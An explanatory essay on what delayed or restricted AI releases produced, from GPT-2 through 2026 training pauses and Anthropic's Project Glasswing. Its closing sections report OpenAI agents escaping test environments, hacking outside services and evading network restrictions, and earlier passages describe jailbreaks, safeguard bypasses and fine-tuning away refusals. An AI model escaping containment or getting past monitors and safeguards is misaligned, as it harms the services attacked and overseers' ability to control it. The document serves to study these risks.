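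Political unity is the other strong argument for the delay. In September 1938 every self-governing Dominion except New Zealand opposed taking a stand against Germany, so Britain might have entered the war without Canada, Australia or South Africa. By January 1939 the Dominions Secretary warned that they would think Britain was finished if it ignored an invasion of the Netherlands. After the occupation of Prague, British opinion also turned firmly against further concessions. Parliament passed conscription, and the wave of strikes that Chamberlain had feared did not follow. Rearmament could not have produced this change, which came mainly from Hitler breaking his word.

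Peden observes that historians often disagree about appeasement because they assume different outcomes under another policy. Those who imagine German divisions stuck in the Czech mountains in October 1938 count the panzers, the fuel and the 30 lost divisions, and conclude that the delay helped Germany. Others start with German bombers over southern England in August 1940, count Spitfires and radar stations, and conclude that it helped Britain. The evidence supports both comparisons. It gives less support to the assumption that France was bound to fall, which Grimwood attributes to Slessor and Collier. In May 1940 France still had about 3,000 tanks against Germany's 2,400, and two British tank battalions briefly alarmed Rommel's division near Arras. Britain could have sent more battalions if it had begun equipping its army in October 1938 instead of the following spring.

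## What delayed AI releases produced from 2019 to 2025

When an AI company delays a model, its competitors keep building theirs, much as Germany kept arming after the Munich Agreement. OpenAI delayed three well-known language models between 2019 and 2025 because it feared misuse or wanted more tests. It used most of that time to learn about the models, and in one case it also made the model much safer. The delays gave people outside the company very little new protection.

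The time before a release can produce three things. *Knowledge about the model* covers what it can do and how people might misuse it. *Safeguards in the model* make it less likely to help with harmful requests. *Defences in society* protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

If a company discovers in testing that its model writes convincing fraudulent emails, the discovery protects nobody until someone acts on it. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, but criminals can then switch to another model. If banks start phoning customers before large transfers, the fraud becomes harder with any model.

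| Model | Extra time | Stated reason | What the time mostly produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months, February to November 2019 | fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | knowledge |
| GPT-4 | about 7 months, August 2022 to March 2023 | finding and reducing risks | knowledge and safeguards |
| gpt-oss | about 3 weeks, July to August 2025 | more safety tests | knowledge |

### GPT-2 and its research partners

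OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

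OpenAI then adopted a *staged release*, publishing progressively larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The scores come from a study by one of the four groups.

| Release in 2019 | Size | Average credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
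|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran this study with Cornell University. In an earlier test, a person had picked the better stories, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the second test, nobody selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each of three model sizes, all from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each size, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. No reader suggested that a machine had written any of the stories, even though one described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

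The difference in scores between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the largest. But this shows only that the largest model added little to what was already public. Scores rose more between the 355 million and 774 million parameter versions, and OpenAI had published the 774 million version two months before Kreps and McCain reported these scores.

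The other studies also described problems without removing them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes an experiment in which researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism *fine-tuned* GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They generated about 50 texts from each resulting model, and the texts mostly kept to the ideology of their source. In a small sample, fine-tuning also made the texts much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

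The University of Oregon was still developing its tests for bias when OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's staff read at least 100 outputs for each of several prompts and found, for example, that GPT-2 usually described criminals as men. They saw no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions. OpenAI included these findings in the documentation to warn users.

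The closest thing to a defence was a program for detecting GPT-2's writing. OpenAI's first attempt, in May, was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version but only 74% accurate on text from the largest. By November it had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest version, in a test where humans had written half the texts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate to be useful on its own.

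An example shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI recommended combining the detector with human judgement and other signs of abuse, such as many accounts sharing one internet address.

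### Replications and the dispute over GPT-2

Other people reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had built a version in about 200 hours. He spent €600 to €800 and used processors that Google lent him. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

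Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their replication of GPT-2 in late August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and noted that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that withholding GPT-2 made little sense when so many people could copy it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

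The students' case was strong by August but weaker in February. Nobody published a model of GPT-2's full size between those months, so OpenAI's decision did delay public access. For about the last two months, the delay gave almost no protection because anyone could download the students' version. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available, but said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

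Some critics suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted publicity. The announcement did attract attention, and when OpenAI monitored online forums, it found users discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to the media coverage. These users showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. No one can check OpenAI's motives, but a company that wanted only publicity had little reason to spend months negotiating research agreements and then publish unflattering results.

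OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had mixed results as a test of a release process. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face withheld some of its models. However, OpenAI could rarely find out how close other laboratories were to matching GPT-2, information it needed to judge whether waiting was worthwhile. Each agreement with a research partner also took a lot of negotiation.

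OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused by November 2019, although Solaiman and colleagues caution that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest most criminals. It still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably.

A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before publishing the parameters. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

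### How testing changed GPT-4

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make early versions behave dangerously, a practice called *red teaming*. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they looked for.

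Unlike the GPT-2 studies, the work on GPT-4 before its release changed the model. By describing the procedure in everyday language, one expert got an early version to help make a dangerous chemical. OpenAI then collected more training examples so that GPT-4 would refuse such requests. During training, another copy of GPT-4 graded its answers against written rules, and good grades acted as a reward. The rules distinguished, for example, a clear refusal from an evasive one, and a harmful answer from a harmless one. OpenAI also used this method to correct needless refusals, such as an early version's refusal to tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes.

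According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with forbidden requests. On sensitive subjects such as medical advice, it followed the company's policy 29% more often. These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much the months of testing before release contributed. The system card, a risk report published with the model, provides more direct evidence because it compares answers from early and final versions of GPT-4. But OpenAI chose the examples by hand, and some of them show failures. When a user asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, the final version wrote one in politer words.

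People could still get around the safeguards with specially written prompts known as *jailbreaks*. Because GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could watch for abuse and keep blocking jailbreaks after the launch. The safeguards probably stopped many casual attempts at misuse, but nobody measured how much harm they prevented, and they did nothing against people using other models. OpenAI promised to recommend ways for society to prepare, but the recommendations would come only after the release.

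### Why open weights need more testing beforehand

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first language model with downloadable parameters since GPT-2, in July 2025. Days before the planned launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the team needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark's explanation: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

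Clark meant that the company could never withdraw it. If a model runs on a company's servers and testers find a dangerous fault ten weeks after launch, the company can block the fault for everyone, so finding it before launch would have prevented ten weeks of exposure. With open weights, the company can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so an earlier test could prevent years of exposure.

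Tests of open-weight models also have to cover modified versions, because anyone with enough skill can fine-tune such a model to remove its safeguards or improve its dangerous abilities. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish could badly underestimate the risk.

### The attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had at least $1 million for computing and could modify such a model but not build one. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and questions from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

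They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model that ran only on the company's servers. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two about equal on average. In cybersecurity, neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without help.

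The study also showed that the built-in safeguards would do little against such an attacker. Fine-tuning removed the refusals without reducing the model's general abilities. OpenAI had also cut several sets of biology-related training data by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that cut.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and SecureBio found fine-tuned gpt-oss 3 to 5 points better on average. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the tests, which made the release easier to justify even though gpt-oss was no safer than before. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology.

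The comparison probably underestimated the Chinese models, because the team did not fine-tune them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in comparing each new model only with existing ones, which is that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little risk. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in 2019, when it judged the largest GPT-2 against the version it had published in August.

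The reassuring results apply only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if AI keeps improving at a similar pace. They call for new ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks and more investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber threats.

### METR's outside review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the study's method. One was METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's reviewers read a draft of the study and records of earlier tests, then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. This was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a higher score there could have changed the verdict on gpt-oss. OpenAI corrected the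 test, which had been overstating performance, and added training data that might improve the model's score.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues say only that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

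The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, which ruled out slower work such as a laboratory trial with novices. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

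### Why so little reached society

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists three things OpenAI hoped to gain time for by delaying GPT-2's release: testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. A company can test for bias largely by itself, but preparation and adaptation depend on others, such as email providers, hospitals and newspaper editors, who have their own budgets and priorities.

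OpenAI gave such organisations little information they could use to prepare before a release. It published most of the gpt-oss findings on the day it released the model, and the GPT-4 system card also came out at launch. The final Cornell results, which showed how readily readers excused errors in false stories, came out with the full GPT-2. They supported more public education about fake text, but nobody could use them to prepare during the nine months before that release.

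GPT-2 was a partial exception. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts from each model size, including the unreleased ones, so anyone could start building a detector six months before the full release. But its agreement with research partners barred them from sharing the model or using it commercially, so an email company could not have used the withheld model in its spam filter. Partners also needed OpenAI's approval to publish their findings.

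*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral body decide who gets early access. Testers could then report problems without fearing that the developer would shut them out next time. The body could also choose organisations able to build defences. Anthropic tried to do this itself in 2026 with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

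## What the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview produced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company gave it only to selected organisations, most of which build or run important software, so they could repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool. These organisations could build defences themselves, unlike the research groups that had studied GPT-2 for OpenAI.

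This restricted release, which Anthropic named Project Glasswing, uncovered software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Companies that owned their code fixed hundreds within weeks. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change, often depend on volunteers, and by November they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It is harder to tell whether ordinary users became safer, because a patch protects only the people who install it.

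### Who had access, and when

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and feared that some would release them carelessly.

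Some of the first flaws Mythos Preview found were very old. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many of its competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

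A week later, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first widely available model of this more powerful class. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but it has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of hacking and block suspicious requests.

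The safeguards kept the most dangerous skills from the public, so the general release did not end the partners' head start. The length of that head start depended on how soon a competitor would offer the same skills without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, became available for download in November, about seven months after Glasswing began.

### The export controls of June 2026

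Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

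Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but if its tests were accurate, the order did little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

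The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Glasswing partners therefore lost access to Anthropic's newest model for at least two weeks, and foreign partners for longer, though the order did not cover the company's other models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

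Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It blocks harmless programming requests more often too, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

### How a flaw gets from discovery to a repaired device

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used in billions of devices. The model worked out how to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used this to run a fake banking site that looked legitimate.

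A discovery like this starts as a *candidate*, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. During *triage*, one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. If it is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a private report for the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. The maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public.

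The maintainers then write, test and release an *upstream patch*. For wolfSSL, each manufacturer must add the corrected library to its product and send out an update, which the device's owner must install. A router that never gets the update stays vulnerable, however quickly the maintainers wrote the patch.

### The open-source counts in May and November

Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software as of 2 November 2026. By then, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and the maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws.

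Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings, so not all reported flaws are among the confirmed ones. It sent another 1,862 after a review, which means more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not been reported this way. Some of these were duplicates or flaws that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

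| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The actual time should be shorter, since some reports will turn out to be mistaken or too minor to fix.

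The May and November figures are not fully comparable. The May figures cover what Mythos Preview had found, while the November figures include other Claude models' findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many duplicates between its October and November updates, which lowered the number of reported flaws.

Patches are probably undercounted as well, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to search for the change itself. But the backlog would have stayed at its May level only if maintainers had patched almost 3,000 more flaws without Anthropic noticing, nearly five times the number of patches it knows about.

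Maintainers seem to have patched the worst flaws first. Anthropic estimated in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. The share patched across all severities was 6%. Part of the backlog therefore consists of less serious flaws that can reasonably wait.

### Why fixing became the limit

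Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla employs programmers who know the code, it decides when to publish a new version, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. So it could complete nearly every step from discovery to installation without waiting for anyone else.

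Other companies also patched their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own programs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. By November, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a third as many of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity, so some of the companies' repairs may have been trivial.

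*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start may have been all that defenders such as Mozilla needed, whereas defences against biological threats take much longer to build. It is plausible that a few weeks is enough for companies with their own programmers and automatic updates, but much less so for volunteer projects.

Many volunteers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Several told Anthropic they had very little time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can include only flaws already patched.

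Suppose a project's only volunteer has ten hours a week and needs five to understand a flaw, fix it and test the fix, so the project can release two patches a week. If an AI model raises the number of reports from two a week to twenty, the volunteer can still release only two patches, and may release fewer because sorting the reports also takes time. Faster discovery helps such a project only if the project also gets more people or better tools for writing patches.

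Payments for finding flaws made the imbalance worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports after low-quality submissions overwhelmed them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, stopped accepting submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty.

Writing a patch can also be difficult. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known, released fixes for two critical flaws. Borek and Linksvayer explain in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that a safe fix had to avoid breaking existing websites and third-party add-ons. Work that followed a 2024 security audit had revealed early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. The PHP Foundation blamed a shortage of resources and weaknesses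 in its own decision-making. Borek and Linksvayer conclude that funders should pay for repairs as well as audits.

Anthropic's original budget had a similar imbalance. It provided up to $100 million for using the model and $4 million for open-source groups, although partners could also use the model to write patches. In June the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

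By November there were some signs of improvement. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, thought the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked. In one part of Linux, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. People still have to review AI-written fixes, but reviewing a fix can take much less time than writing one.

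### Serious flaws disclosed by large organisations

Anthropic's open-source counts leave out most of its partners' work on their own products. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux, published in a public database. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the most they had published in one month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

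Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so this increase probably reflects many real repairs. It continued into the autumn at Microsoft. The company's monthly security release had covered about 100 flaws on average before June, but Cisco's research arm, Talos, counted 975 in September's release and 1,415 in October's.

Nobody knows how much of the increase came from Glasswing. OpenAI started a similar effort, and many security teams were using models that anyone could buy. Epoch AI adds that part of the increase may have come from more people looking for flaws.

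### VulnCheck's criticisms

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has compared Anthropic's claims with the public ledger in which Anthropic records a digital fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprints let outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details.

Garrity's most important criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures support him. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. Anthropic also says that it and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, but does not explain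 how they rated them, so that total may be too high as well.

He also noticed that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic reported 421 on its summary page. Anthropic waits some time after a patch comes out before naming the affected project, which may explain some of the difference. But it does not reconcile the two numbers in its description of the method.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Part of the discrepancy comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a finding as real even if someone has already reported the flaw or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The percentage therefore measures how often the model identified a genuine fault, a lower standard than finding a new flaw worth repairing. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received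 five findings from Mythos, and only one was a security flaw. Anthropic later removed duplicates, which also suggests that Garrity was partly right.

Slow reporting wastes some of the discoveries. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate flaws at its early pace. Since then, Anthropic has added about 15,000 candidates and 3,500 reports. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Attackers with a similar model could find some of the unreported flaws before maintainers learn of them.

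### Attacks since the release

Evidence on attacks is mixed. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that about 45% more flaws became public in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 5 to 10%. Greig (2026) summarises a Google study that counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The two increases are hard to compare because the studies cover different periods and VulnCheck, the source of Garrity's figures, gathers reports from a wider range of sources.

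Both studies suggest that attackers used only a small fraction of the newly published flaws. Defenders might have repaired the dangerous ones in time, or attackers might have had little need for new flaws. Cisco Talos (2026) found that 46% of the flaws under active attack in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Mistakes in the criminals' code probably made the attack fail, and the makers have since released a patch (SiliconANGLE, *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit*, 2026). By November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an AI system that attacked flaws without human input, though those flaws already had patches (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

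A new patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's researchers think AI may have made this easier than finding new flaws, and they attribute the rise in attacks mainly to flaws that already had patches. More patches could therefore put users who are slow to update in greater danger, at least for a while.

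Attackers appear to be getting faster. Among exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, although Garrity notes that better detection could explain some of the drop. Attackers exploited 23% of these flaws on or before the day they became public, down from 29%. Installing patches quickly does little against such early attacks, which are the kind Glasswing could prevent by finding and fixing the flaw first.

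### How quickly people install patches

Companies were already taking longer to install patches before Mythos Preview. Their median time to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). One security firm saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco and Openwave products even though patches were available, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies until 24 November to install the patches.

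Organisations can't safely install every patch at once, because a faulty one can stop a working system. Within about a week that November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that hurried patching may have contributed. Testing each patch first would make such failures less likely but would also give attackers more time.

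Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. Few hospitals or water companies could do the same. Verizon's figures stop in 2025, so they can't show whether smaller organisations have patched any faster since Glasswing began.

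## What AI companies did with pauses and held-back releases in 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no large company agreed to pause. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their training, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. OpenAI spent its two pauses mainly on finding and fixing weaknesses in its security. Anthropic's delay lasts until January 2027, so its results are still unknown.

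### The six months after the 2023 letter

The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the rules were meant to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the signatories didn't say how anyone would establish that. They wanted governments to use the time to set up regulators, track large computing clusters, decide who would be liable for harm and pay for more safety research.

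Some of this work happened without a pause. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. Britain funded the team that later became AISI. In September Anthropic published rules for when it would stop training a model, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which links precautions to a model's level of dangerous ability. But each company wrote its own rules, and no independent body had the power to enforce them.

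Development continued in the meantime. Google was training its first Gemini models, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause might have had little effect on his company.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided project by project what could safely resume.

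A second warning came in early August from tests of Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, which had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

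On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

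OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers between its models and the internet, so that a single failure would not let a model out. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered some training with tools. Under the new rules, automated monitors cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

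Like a stockpile, this protection has to be maintained. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company has to keep using that much computing power for monitoring after the pause, while a competitor with weaker monitoring can use the same amount for research.

The August measures did not hold up OpenAI's products for long. By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At a staff meeting, Altman had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. At the time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, but only because Astra's existing users needed so much computing power.

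### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, got past the network restrictions in its training environment and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reports that an automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. The monitoring that OpenAI had expanded in August therefore detected the breach, but the network restrictions failed to prevent it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) likewise describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient.

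OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its newest models, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. It blocked the escape route in two places and abandoned the affected training run. The reward system in that run already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI planned a new run with more training against them.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training, without internet access, on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a better test than checking that staff had installed the new controls, though the agents could have missed some flaws.

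The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released a new version only months later, after OpenAI reported the flaw. In a wider review that began after the July attack, OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

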